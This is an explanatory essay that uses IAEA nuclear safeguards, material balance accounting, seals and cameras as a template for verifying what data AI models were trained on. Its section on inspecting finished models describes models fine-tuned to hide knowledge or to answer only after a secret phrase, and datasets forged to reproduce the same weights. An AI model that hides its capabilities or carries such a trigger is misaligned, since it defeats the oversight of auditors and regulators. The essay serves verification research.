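# Nuclear material accountancy and continuity of knowledge as a template for tracking AI training data

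## What each kind of inspector must establish

Nuclear material accountancy means measuring uranium and plutonium, recording what enters and leaves defined areas, and having independent inspectors check the records. It is the core of the system the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that countries with civilian nuclear industries are not also making bombs. Some AI governance researchers now look to that system as a model for checking compliance with rules on AI. In one version of the idea, developers would keep accounts of the data they use to train their models, as plant operators do for plutonium, and an outsider would audit those accounts.

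A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, and an inspector there has to establish that none of the plutonium left peaceful use. In a data centre where a company trains a language model under a rule against certain texts, an inspector would have to establish that none of those texts entered the training run. Both inspectors have to establish that something did not happen, and both rely on records kept by the party that would want to falsify them. But the nuclear inspector is looking for a loss, which shows up when someone counts what is left, while the data-centre inspector is looking for an addition, which leaves nothing missing if nobody recorded it.

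### The nuclear inspector

The IAEA is an intergovernmental body in Vienna, founded in 1957. Its safeguards are the technical measures it uses to verify states' promises about their nuclear material. Most of those promises come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines such an agreement as covering all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, and as giving the agency both the right and the obligation to verify that none of it goes into weapons. The operation is modest for its reach, since the agency's 2024 safeguards brochure lists 848 staff and a regular budget of €162 million, alongside 1,367 facilities and other locations and 3,136 field verifications during 2023.

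The standard text of these agreements, reproduced in the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), defines the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. This wording makes the inspector's job easier because diversion for unknown purposes counts, so inspectors do not have to find a bomb or prove that anyone intends to build one. They also do not have to trace every gram, since the objective covers only significant quantities. For plutonium, that is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The glossary states that absolute assurance is impossible, and the agency instead offers "credible assurances".

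The operator of a nuclear plant measures its material and keeps the books. A national authority, or a shared regional one such as Euratom in Europe, sets the rules for those books, audits them and reports to the IAEA. The state's initial report covers all its nuclear material, and the agency uses it to build an inventory that it updates with every later report. Inspectors then compare the plant's records with the state's reports and check that the material is there, which the IAEA likens to auditing a bank. They count, weigh and sample the material, then use a simple sum, the material balance equation, to compare the amount expected from the books with the amount measured.

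*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives a good reason to rely so heavily on the suspect's own reports. A state with something to hide has to tell detailed lies if it must file detailed reports, and detailed lies are easier to catch. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. The agency listed the mismatch in a report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

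### Correct and complete

Accounting that starts with a state's declaration can cover only what the state declared. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq, a state under comprehensive safeguards, had been running a clandestine weapons programme. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors affirmed that inspectors must verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Under the IAEA's guidance, a declaration is correct if it accurately describes the types and quantities of the declared material, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared.

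Completeness is much the harder of the two to establish. Baker finds that the older system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb. The Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement, addressed this by giving inspectors more information and access to more places. Baker knows of no major failure of the system with that protocol in force.

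The agency's annual conclusions reflect this difference. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, a favorable conclusion is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has the protocol, the agency may conclude that *all* nuclear material did. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency has drawn the wider conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others that have both agreements in force. A pending evaluation does not imply wrongdoing, but almost three decades after the protocol was introduced, the agency has not yet established completeness for nearly half of the states that have granted the extra access.

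Inspectors sometimes cannot reach a conclusion. The European Union noted with "grave concern" that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, because inspectors could not verify it. That is different from a finding that Iran diverted the material. An inspector of training data would also need to be able to report "could not verify" as a result separate from compliance or violation.

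### What goes into a model

A language model is, in substance, a very long list of numbers, its weights. The developer starts with random weights and a corpus, which is a collection of text: web pages, books, computer code, scientific papers. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training then repeats one operation a great many times. The software feeds in a batch of text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a formula, the loss, scores how badly the predictions missed the real text. Calculus supplies the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The software then nudges every weight the other way:

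W(t+1) = W(t) − η · ∇L(W(t), B(t))

W(t) is the full set of weights at step t, B(t) is the batch, L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the step size. Optimisers used in practice refine this rule, but the principle is the same. Each step is called a gradient update. Every batch can change every weight, so no weight can be attributed to any one document afterwards. The developer occasionally saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment.

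Training starts with pretraining on a general corpus, today typically trillions of tokens, which gives the model its broad knowledge of language and facts. Fine-tuning then updates the same weights on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, such as example conversations or worked solutions. Because data enters at every stage, a rule has to specify which stages it covers.

A hypothetical treaty might list 2,000 virology papers by title and bar developers of large models from using any of them in pretraining. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a similar policy option, an agreement to filter particularly dangerous knowledge out of training data, and judges this moderately easy to do but harder to verify. The small size of the list suggests why. At roughly 10,000 tokens a paper, it comes to 20 million tokens, or two parts in a million of a 10-trillion-token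 corpus. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats a rule on 90% of a frontier model's training data as within its scope, but not necessarily a rule on all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing. The virology rule is of the stricter kind, since it applies to all the pretraining data.

The nuclear terms "correct" and "complete" apply quite well to a developer's list of the files in a pretraining corpus. The list is correct if every file matches its description and was really used in the run, and complete if nothing else was used. A developer could hide barred papers inside a file labelled as a veterinary textbook, but anyone who opened the file could find them. It is simpler to leave the papers off the list and declare everything else truthfully, since every entry then checks out. Compliance with a ban on particular data is therefore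 mostly a question of completeness, which nuclear inspectors found much harder to verify than correctness.

The developer might also train on the 2,000 unlisted papers outside the declared run, by taking a checkpoint to another data centre, continuing pretraining there, and bringing the weights back. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, so the IAEA lists undeclared activity at declared sites and undeclared activity elsewhere in the state as separate things to detect.

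### Why the finished model cannot settle the matter

Inspectors need these records because they cannot reliably tell from a finished model what its developer trained it on. Testing gives some evidence, but more when the model shows knowledge than when it doesn't. If the model recites long passages from a listed paper, that is strong evidence that the paper was in the corpus. Good answers to virology questions are weaker evidence, because the model may have learned the same facts from textbooks that the rule allows. If it answers badly, the papers may never have been in the corpus, but the developer may also have fine-tuned the model to refuse such questions or to answer them only after a secret phrase, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way.

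Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make the general point that tests limited to a model's inputs and outputs are of limited use, since a developer can hide a model's capabilities. If skilled testers repeatedly fail to find the knowledge, the model is less likely to have it. That might reasonably satisfy someone who cares only about what the model can do in practice, but it would not show that the developer kept the rule, which is about what data went into training.

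An inspector who reads the weights directly faces a different obstacle, because two datasets can produce the same weights. For example, a toy model could have a single weight w, which it predicts for every input, and use half the squared error as its loss. The average gradient is then w − 3 on both the batch {2, 4} and the batch {3, 3}. From the same starting point, training on either batch takes identical steps, passes through identical checkpoints and ends at the same w, so an inspector couldn't tell from the result which batch was used.

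A dishonest developer may deliberately look for a second dataset that matches the model's weights, although a real model has billions of weights and nobody would find a match by accident. Choi and colleagues describe published attacks that use artificial training examples to push the weights in a direction the attacker chooses. They therefore require that, under any sound scheme, the developer be unable to find a second dataset that would yield the same weights if training were done honestly, even given a great deal of time. The weights alone do not meet that condition, so the developer must accept constraints on the training run, such as a fixed starting point and a fixed order of data.

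Baker explains that the IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both elements are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Text lacks both properties, so an inspector who wants to know what a model was trained on needs evidence from the time of training.

Besides helping to enforce bans, that evidence can guide testing. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor who knows, for example, that a corpus contained many texts on writing software exploits can test the model for that ability.

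Computer scientists call the party that makes a claim about its training run the prover, and the party that checks the claim the verifier. In the scheme of Choi and colleagues, the prover hands over a training transcript containing the data in order, the code and settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints. A Proof-of-Training-Data is a protocol the verifier could use to confirm that this data, and no other, produced the weights. The scheme assumes that the prover is willing to lie, but only if it expects to get away with it. The nuclear agreements similarly aim to deter violations through the risk of early detection. A verifier need not catch every lie if the risk of being caught is high enough to deter lying.

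In nuclear safeguards, the prover is the state, backed by its plant operators, and the verifier is the IAEA. The roles are less settled for AI. The verifier might be a regulator checking a company or one government checking another, and the scheme has no counterpart to the national authority between them. It also assumes that the verifier may see the data and the weights and will keep them secret, a demanding condition for rival powers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests instead that specially built chips could attest whether a developer had trained a model on particular types of data.

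### Three views of the comparison

On one view, training data can be recorded in a ledger much like the one used for nuclear material, with each dataset logged as it arrives and an inspector reconciling the ledger with the resulting model.

A rival view is that inspectors should count computation rather than data, checking that the workloads a developer declares add up to what its chips could have performed. Baker's position is close to this. His lessons for AI concern large-scale training and verification mechanisms built into the chips, and he thinks enough preparation would reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before.

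Sceptics say the comparison fails because a developer can copy a barred text and use the copy, leaving the original untouched where the inspector last saw it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI is putting pressure on institutions to move faster. The dispute among the three views, though, depends largely on whether anyone can trace a paraphrase or translation of a listed virology paper back to the original, and on how many of the 2,000 papers a developer would have to slip in to affect the model.

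## How nuclear material is counted

Accounting for nuclear material begins with the plant's design. A state must send the IAEA preliminary information on a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, and more detail as the work proceeds. This "design information" covers the layout, the form and quantity of the material, the route it will take and the operator's methods for measuring it. The agency has to work out where in the plant the material can be measured reliably, and it wants the information early because pipework is hard to move once it has carried plutonium.

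The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (Thorp) at Sellafield, in north-west England, illustrates the remaining steps. It recovered uranium and plutonium from spent fuel, and in 2005 its accounts belatedly showed that a large quantity of both was missing.

### From the layout to the ledger

The agency first divides a plant into material balance areas, where people can determine the quantity in every transfer in or out, and the stock inside when needed. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) lists the typical areas at Thorp as fuel storage, the "head end" where staff dissolved the fuel, chemical separation, and the two lines that made plutonium and uranium oxide powders. Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss but require more measurements at their borders. A state may also ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process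 step, and AI developers would probably want a similar arrangement.

Within and between these areas, the agency picks key measurement points, where the material is in a measurable form. Nobody could weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel rod arriving at Thorp, so the first recorded figure was calculated from the reactor's operating records. The first measurement came after the fuel had been dissolved, in one of two accountancy tanks. Staff stirred the solution so that a sample would represent the whole tank, sent the sample to a laboratory, and weighed the tank, which hung from load cells outside the radiation shielding. They could then calculate the kilograms of plutonium from the weight, density and concentration.

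Each tankful could then be recorded as a batch, a portion of material whose quantity and composition are determined by a single set of measurements. A batch can also be one fuel assembly or a group of drums. Each batch has an identifier unique within the area and a recorded weight, in grams for plutonium. The operator keeps the source data, which are the raw weights, concentrations, isotopic ratios and calibration readings from which an auditor could recalculate the recorded weight. The operator also reports whether it measured the batch in that area, relied on a measurement from another area, or copied an earlier figure without measuring again.

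The operator records every change in a general ledger. The book inventory is the amount of material that should be there on a given day, calculated by taking the last physical stocktake, adding what has come in since and subtracting what has gone out. Anyone who corrects an entry must identify the original, so the mistake stays visible. The state sends inventory change reports to the agency within 30 days of the end of the month in which the changes occurred, so a report of a transfer on 1 March may not reach the agency until 30 April.

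### The stocktake and the inspectors

The operator must periodically check what material is actually present. Thorp shut down for a physical inventory at least every six months, and typically after each campaign (a run of fuel belonging to one customer). The operator lists every batch present, and the state sends the list to the agency with a material balance report, also within 30 days.

Inspectors arrive during the stocktake or soon after. They compare the ledger with the plant's operating records and with documents such as shipping papers, then measure a random sample of items themselves. Counting drums or holding a radiation detector against them is quick, and will reveal a drum that someone has emptied. To detect the removal of only a few per cent of the contents, inspectors need to weigh the drum precisely and take a sample for chemical analysis. They also test the operator's instruments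 on reference materials whose composition the agency knows, because a faulty scale can produce much the same discrepancy as deliberate removal.

In the last step, the agency uses records to match each shipment from one area to a receipt in another, at home or abroad, and writes to states twice a year about the results. The shipper's and receiver's figures rarely agree exactly. If the shipper recorded 100 kg in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the 5 kg gap goes into the accounts as a shipper/receiver difference. This check is hard to cheat on international transfers, because a state that falsifies a shipment needs another state to falsify the receipt.

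### Material unaccounted for

For each area and each period between stocktakes, the operator reduces all of this to one number, material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of all increases, Y is the sum of all decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory. Suppose a small reprocessing plant starts the year with 60 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, and sends out 790 kg in products and measured waste. Its book inventory is 70 kg. If the physical inventory at the end of the year is 67 kg, MUF is 3 kg.

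The next year starts from the 67 kg that staff found, so the missing 3 kg drops out of the running stock. The agency therefore also adds up MUF over several periods. CNIC's *Data*, a Japanese campaign group's review of the country's plutonium stocks in 2004, explains that the MUF for any one year may be less than a bomb's worth while the total over several years is more.

Whether 3 kg is a concern depends on the form of the material. Fuel assemblies in a store are separate, identifiable items, so checking the stock means counting them, reading their numbers and making sure that nobody has opened them. MUF there should be zero, and any other value means that the books contain a mistake or an assembly is missing. When the material is a liquid, powder or gas, every term in the equation is a measurement with some error, and some of the material sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA therefore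 expects a MUF other than zero at such "bulk" plants, and it can even be negative, an apparent gain.

This makes bulk plants the better place to hide a theft. An operator can leave the records accurate and hope that the shortfall passes for measurement error. The operator can also falsify the records so that they balance, in which case an inspector has to measure the right container to detect the falsification. Stolen plutonium can also be written off as waste or radioactive decay, so the agency watches for trends in those entries and treats unverified ones with suspicion.

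The files in a training corpus are more like fuel assemblies than like solution in a tank, since software can count them without error. A ledger of data would to that extent avoid the measurement problem, but a gap in the equation itself would still affect it. If an operator runs 10 kg of undeclared plutonium through a plant and removes all of it before the stocktake, X and Y are both 10 kg too low, the omissions cancel, and MUF does not change. The balance works only if somebody is sure they have seen everything that crossed the boundary, which is one reason the agency also uses seals and cameras.

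To judge a MUF at a bulk plant, the operator and the agency estimate the error in each measurement and combine the errors into a standard deviation for the whole balance, written σ. The IAEA publishes the relative errors it considers achievable in normal operation, based on experience up to the 1970s. They are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate waste stores. For the 800 kg that entered the small plant, an error of 1% gives a σ of 8 kg. A MUF of 3 kg is well within that, so inspectors can't tell from it whether any material is missing.

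### How much matters, and how soon

The agency compares such uncertainties with the significant quantity, which varies with the material. It is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low enriched uranium. At 4% enrichment, nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they are not the same as critical masses, the minimum amounts that will sustain a chain reaction.

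A second set of estimates, called conversion times, gives the time a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium oxide or nitrate | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
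| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, including the non-nuclear parts of the bomb, though they exclude the time needed for transport and final assembly.

How often inspectors check nuclear material depends on how quickly a state could turn it into weapon parts. If inspectors came only once a year, a state could remove plutonium oxide the week after they left and have weapon parts within a month, so they also check this material between annual stocktakes. They can check spent fuel less often, and low enriched uranium less often still. The International Atomic Energy Agency drew up a standard timetable between 1988 and 1995, assuming that any state might have the workshops needed to make weapon parts. It now adjusts the frequency for each state, taking account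 of the state's nuclear industry and record of cooperation.

Interim checks are meant to detect what the agency calls abrupt diversion, the removal of a significant quantity at once. A state might instead take small amounts throughout the year, which the agency calls protracted diversion. Inspectors rely heavily on the material balance to detect protracted diversion, although this is where the method is weakest.

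### What a 1% error can hide

A large plant might process 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. Thorp could have processed that much in about 230 days at its maximum rate of 5 tonnes of fuel a day, with about 7 kg of plutonium per tonne, although its actual average rate was nearer half the maximum. With the expected error of 1%, σ is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors have to choose a MUF above which they raise an alarm. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing, the threshold is 1.645σ, or about 132 kg, assuming that the errors follow the usual bell curve. A real loss shifts the whole curve upwards by the amount lost. For 95% of the shifted curve to lie above the threshold, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645σ. The smallest loss that they can detect with 95% probability is therefore

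(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

or about 33 significant quantities. The IAEA gives 1% as a typical false alarm rate, which would raise the figure to about 318 kg. The sum also looks bad from the other end. Someone who took exactly 8 kg over the year would shift the curve by a tenth of σ and raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

The problem is worse at larger plants. According to CNIC, the much smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai in Japan separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004. A 1% error on that is 2.6 kg, and 3.29 times that is about 8.5 kg, so the same method with the same instruments could find a loss of roughly one significant quantity. Better instruments help at a large plant, but taking more readings reduces only random errors. If a scale reads 0.5% high every time, repeating the weighing won't remove the error from the total.

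### Closing the balance more often

Near real time accountancy addresses the problem by shortening the period each balance covers. The operator keeps detailed records of the plutonium in each item and vessel, including the uncertainty of every measurement, and makes them available to the agency almost immediately. Where the plutonium inside running equipment cannot be measured, the operator has to estimate it by a documented method. The agency can then close a balance as often as every month, for example, without waiting for the plant to shut down.

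In the 8,000 kg plant, about 667 kg passes through in a month. If the error is still 1%, σ for the month is 6.7 kg, and a sudden loss of 22 kg would trigger an alarm within weeks with 95% probability, compared with 263 kg for a yearly test. However, twelve tests a year produce more false alarms than one. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. To bring that back to 5%, inspectors would have to raise the monthly threshold, which would increase the detectable loss to about 28.5 kg, still more than three significant quantities.

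The method is much less effective against slow theft. Someone who takes 8 kg over a year in equal monthly amounts removes 0.67 kg a month, a tenth of the monthly σ, so no single month looks odd. Inspectors can add the months together. If the monthly errors were independent, they would partly cancel, leaving a σ of about 23 kg for the year. If the errors all come from one miscalibrated instrument, they add up in full and σ is back at 80 kg. A real plant would fall somewhere in between.

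Errors in estimating how much material is inside the equipment also shift MUF from one month to the next. If the operator overestimates the stock at the end of March, MUF will be too low for March and too high by the same amount for April. The yearly total is unaffected, but a theft in March becomes harder to detect at the time, when detecting it would be most useful.

### Thorp: a leak that looked like a mistake

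At Thorp, enough material was missing for the accounts to show it clearly, but the plant still took months to find it. By April 2005, about 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel had leaked onto the floor of a sealed cell. *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, a case study from the Royal Academy of Engineering's Engineering X programme, puts the contents at 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium (twenty significant quantities). The steel-lined cell held all of it, and nobody was hurt.

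The accounting system had helped cause the leak. The accountancy tanks hung free so that staff could weigh them, and swayed when jets of liquid stirred their contents. Burrows and colleagues explain that from 1996 the operators stirred for longer, and with the tanks only partly full, to see whether this made the plutonium measurements more accurate. The extra movement eventually cracked a feed pipe.

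The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International described the events, drawing on the operator's own inquiry. Staff compared the amount of material entering in the fuel with the amount measured in the tanks, and the two normally agreed to within 0.45%. For a campaign that ended in early August 2004, the difference was 0.59%, which raised no concern. On 17 March 2005, the figure for the next campaign was 3%. An independent check confirmed it, but staff attributed it to an error in a complicated calculation, and the plant kept running. Final results on 13 and 14 April showed differences of 3.9% and 9%. The safeguards staff had been increasingly concerned for weeks, but nobody in operational management knew this until these results came in. The operations managers were then asked for an urgent camera inspection that weekend, but did not know why. They thought it unreasonable to leave all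 the work to the shift team, and the inspection slipped to the following week. The camera found the liquid on 20 April, eight months after the first unusual figure and almost five weeks after the 3% result.

The accountants did find the leak through their calculations when the plant's other warnings had failed. The level gauge in the cell had stuck. A sample taken from the cell floor in August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, but a computer link was down, so the laboratory faxed the result, and nobody entered it into the system until the leak was discovered.

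The 9% difference was twenty times the normal margin, which made it clearly significant, but it did not show what had caused the discrepancy. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that everyone from operators to managers thought a loss of this size impossible and assumed an error in the paperwork. The IAEA and Euratom both had a continuous presence at the plant, with their own instruments. Since honest staff explained away a real loss for five weeks, a dishonest operator could presumably give inspectors the same explanation and gain at least as much time.

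### Tokai: plutonium in the dust and in the waste

Two plants at Japan's Tokai nuclear complex each had a large discrepancy. In 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group, asked the US State Department to seek the closure of one of them, a fuel fabrication plant where 70 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. According to The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium*, that was enough for nine bombs. That May, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) by the anti-nuclear group WISE, Japanese officials confirmed that the plutonium had settled as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it. A spokesman for the operator said it had never expected so much to stick.

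Material of this kind, called hold-up, is hard to account for because people may know where it is without knowing how much is there. Operators mostly estimate the amount with models of the equipment, which are less accurate than ordinary measurements. Cleaning and changing filters recover some of it, but the IAEA notes that the rest may come out only when the owner dismantles the plant, so a discrepancy can remain unresolved as long as the equipment is in use. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* quoted a Dr. Takagi, who thought diversion unlikely but warned that other countries might suspect it if the agency could not establish exactly where the plutonium was.

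The second case, at the reprocessing plant next door, took longer. In January 2003 the government announced that the plant, which had extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium since 1977, should have extracted 206 kg more. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that by April the government had explained most of the gap. It traced 106 kg to the liquid waste, some of which the plant had since turned into glass. Another 29 kg had decayed in storage. Plutonium accounts normally include such losses, because half of any stock of the isotope plutonium-241 decays in about 14 years. A further 12 kg had probably stayed in the discarded fuel tubes, which left 59 kg unexplained.

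Japan agreed in 1996 to random sampling of the waste tanks, and by 1998 the results differed from the operator's declarations, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The IAEA inspectors' independent measurements had revealed the problem, but the public explanation came five years later, and some of the errors may have been two decades old.

The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, but less than 1% of the plutonium that the plant had extracted. By the agency's own standard, it could be measurement error alone, particularly as the expected total relied on estimates of how much plutonium the reactors had made. The agency endorsed the revised figures and said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, though the balance alone could not have justified that confidence. According to CNIC, when critics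 raise such gaps, the Japanese government replies that material balances are not the only safeguard and points to the seals and surveillance.

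## How seals and cameras preserve knowledge between inspections

A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since an inspector closed it. If nobody has, the inspector can keep using the last measurement of what is inside. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, an unbroken assurance that nobody has changed, moved or replaced what inspectors verified earlier. The agency maintains it with containment (physical barriers such as walls, tanks and lids) and surveillance (observation by an inspector or a recording device).

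Inspectors need seals and cameras because they are rarely present at most sites. In 2023, they averaged just over two field verifications per site. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues note in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) that comprehensive safeguards agreements explicitly provide for seals and cameras as well as inspections and sampling.

Measurement remains the basis of the system, and the IAEA's glossary describes containment and surveillance as a complement to it. They mainly save inspectors work. Without seals, inspectors at a store of a thousand plutonium drums would have to weigh and sample a fair number of them at every visit, including some they had sampled the time before. During a stocktake, seals also prevent an operator from moving an already counted drum to the next room and presenting it again. Inspectors also use seals to protect their instruments, their working papers,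 and samples on the way to the laboratory. If they can't measure a batch straight away, they can "freeze" it under seal until they can.

A seal preserves what the inspectors believed when they applied it, including any mistakes. If an operator swapped a drum's contents for something harmless before it was sealed, and the inspector only counted the drum, the error will stay in the records until someone measures the contents, even if the seal is intact.

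### Seals

A seal joins the movable parts of a container, such as its lid and body, so that nobody can get inside without opening the seal or breaking the container. Its purpose is to make sure that anyone who gets in leaves a trace. Unlike a lock, it isn't meant to keep people out, and anyone with a pair of cutters can usually get past it.

The agency uses two kinds of seal. A passive seal has no electronics and can be used only once. The inspector threads a metal wire or fibre-optic cable through a container's lid and closes the seal on it. Each seal has its own number and unique patterns or markings on its body, so inspectors can detect a forgery that copies only the number. They check some passive seals on the spot with an electronic reader and send others back to headquarters.

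An active seal contains a battery-powered circuit that continuously monitors a loop, typically of fibre-optic cable, and logs every opening and closing. This log gives inspectors more information than a passive seal, which can show only that someone opened it since the last visit. Inspectors can reuse an active seal and, in some places, check it remotely. Cryptography protects its identity and data.

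A sealing system consists of the seal, the container and the means of attachment, such as the wire and the holes it passes through. Inspectors have to examine all three, because an intact seal proves little if somebody has cut a hole in the back of the drum and welded it shut, or if the lid comes off with the wire still in place. The underside of a heavy container is especially awkward to check, so the agency runs a second seal between the container and something immovable. If that seal is intact, nobody has lifted the container, and inspectors don't have to lift it to check the underside.

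The closest equivalent to a seal for data is a hash commitment, a short digital fingerprint of a dataset. The developer submits it in advance so that any later change to the dataset can be detected.

### Cameras, monitors and the data they produce

Seals suit material that nobody needs to touch. In a working area such as a fuel pool, where cranes move things every day, the agency relies on cameras. Inspectors review the recordings with special software.

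It also installs unattended monitors, which take measurements without an inspector present. Some reactors refuel while running, and detectors there count the used fuel bundles on their way to the storage pool. At some research reactors, instruments measure the coolant's temperature and flow to determine how much heat the reactor produced, which can reveal whether the operator used the reactor to make undeclared nuclear material. Other detectors measure radiation at doorways and hatches, and could register undeclared plutonium that passes through a plant between stocktakes without affecting MUF.

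All this equipment stays for months in a building that belongs to the party under inspection, who might replace a camera's output with old pictures. The agency therefore needs authentication, meaning assurance that the data are genuine and came from that particular device. If someone compromises a component that a device's security depends on, the agency can't authenticate the device's data or draw any conclusion from them. Before approving equipment, the agency reviews the design for weaknesses, sometimes with outside experts. It shares some equipment with a state or plant operator, under an agreement intended to keep its findings independent.

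A breakdown can leave as serious a gap in the agency's knowledge as tampering. If a camera stops working the day after an inspection and nobody checks it until the next one, the gap lasts several months. Devices therefore also produce "state of health" data, which show whether they are working properly. If the agency receives these data often enough, it can repair a fault before the next check is due. Where the state agrees, devices send both health data and measurements to Vienna or a regional office. This lets the agency plan inspections better, make fewer of them, and sometimes repair devices remotely. Each device also keeps its own recording as a backup.

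### Two measures where remeasurement is hard

If a seal on a drum of plutonium oxide fails, inspectors can reweigh the drum and take another sample. Repeating those measurements on a thick steel container of used fuel would be slow, expensive and dangerous. When material is this difficult to verify, the agency normally applies two containment or surveillance measures together.

Adding a second safeguard to each container reduces how often inspectors must re-verify the contents. Suppose, for illustration, that a store holds 1,000 containers, each with one seal, and that 2% of seals fail by accident each year. Inspectors would have to re-verify 20 containers a year. If each container also has a second safeguard with the same failure rate, and the failures are independent, both will fail on an average of only two containers every five years. The reduction is smaller if the same event can disable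 both safeguards. Two cameras on the same electrical circuit will both stop recording in a power cut, whereas a seal with its own battery will keep working.

### One container, from loading to the next inspection

Suppose a power station wants to move 10 tonnes of used fuel from its pool into a dry storage canister. At Thorp's figure of about 7 kg of plutonium per tonne, the fuel contains about 70 kg, almost nine significant quantities. Nobody will want to reopen the canister once the operator has welded it shut, so the inspectors have to finish their checks before then.

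Checks begin in the pool, where used fuel gives off a blue glow. An inspector looking straight down at the glow through a special viewer can tell real fuel from a dummy. The inspector also compares the assemblies' identification numbers with the operator's list. Cameras and radiation detectors then follow the fuel into the canister. A computer system compares each movement the operator declares with what the instruments recorded, and if the two match, it notifies the operator that welding can begin.

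The canister goes into a storage container. Inspectors put an active seal on the lid, run a second seal from the container to a fixed point on the floor, and record both seals' identities. A camera covers the hall. Over the following months, the lid seal transmits its log and the camera transmits its state of health.

At the next inspection, the inspectors check the container for cuts and fresh welds, trace the full length of the cable, confirm that both seals are the ones they fitted, and review the log and the camera recordings. If everything is in order, they carry the earlier result forward without measuring the plutonium again. The operator marks such a figure in its accounts with the code T, for "tagged".

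### When a seal breaks

If a forklift snaps the cable on the lid, the operator has to notify the agency by the fastest means available, and the seal's log will record the break. The agency calls this an anomaly. It does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, since seals also break by accident and staff sometimes have to break them in an emergency. The agency and a state can also agree in advance that the operator may remove a particular seal after giving notice.

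The inspectors would probably check the camera's recording first. If it shows the truck hitting the cable and the lid staying in place, the camera has preserved continuity of knowledge, and a new seal is enough. If the camera also failed, the inspectors no longer know that the contents are unchanged.

In such cases, the agency settles the matter by verifying the nuclear material itself. Plutonium and uranium do not disappear, apart from some predictable decay, so if all of the material is still there, it hardly matters what happened while nobody was watching. This is a great advantage of accounting for a physical substance, but inspectors must be able to reach the material and have a reliable earlier figure to compare it with. In Iran, they currently cannot reach the uranium and have no reliable earlier figure for centrifuges.

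### Iran, 2021–2022: the cameras come down

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran's 2015 deal with six powers, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored more than nuclear material. It watched the production of centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and kept seals and cameras on the equipment that made their rotor tubes and bellows. It also tracked heavy water, which some reactors use, and uranium ore concentrate, the product of uranium mills. A secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges and uranium that nobody had counted.

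The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later, Iran began to abandon its own commitments one at a time, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped observing them altogether and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The agency's equipment stayed in place for a while, but Iran did not respond to requests for access to it. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Board of Governors that his confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had been declining and had recently fallen much further, according to the Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation.

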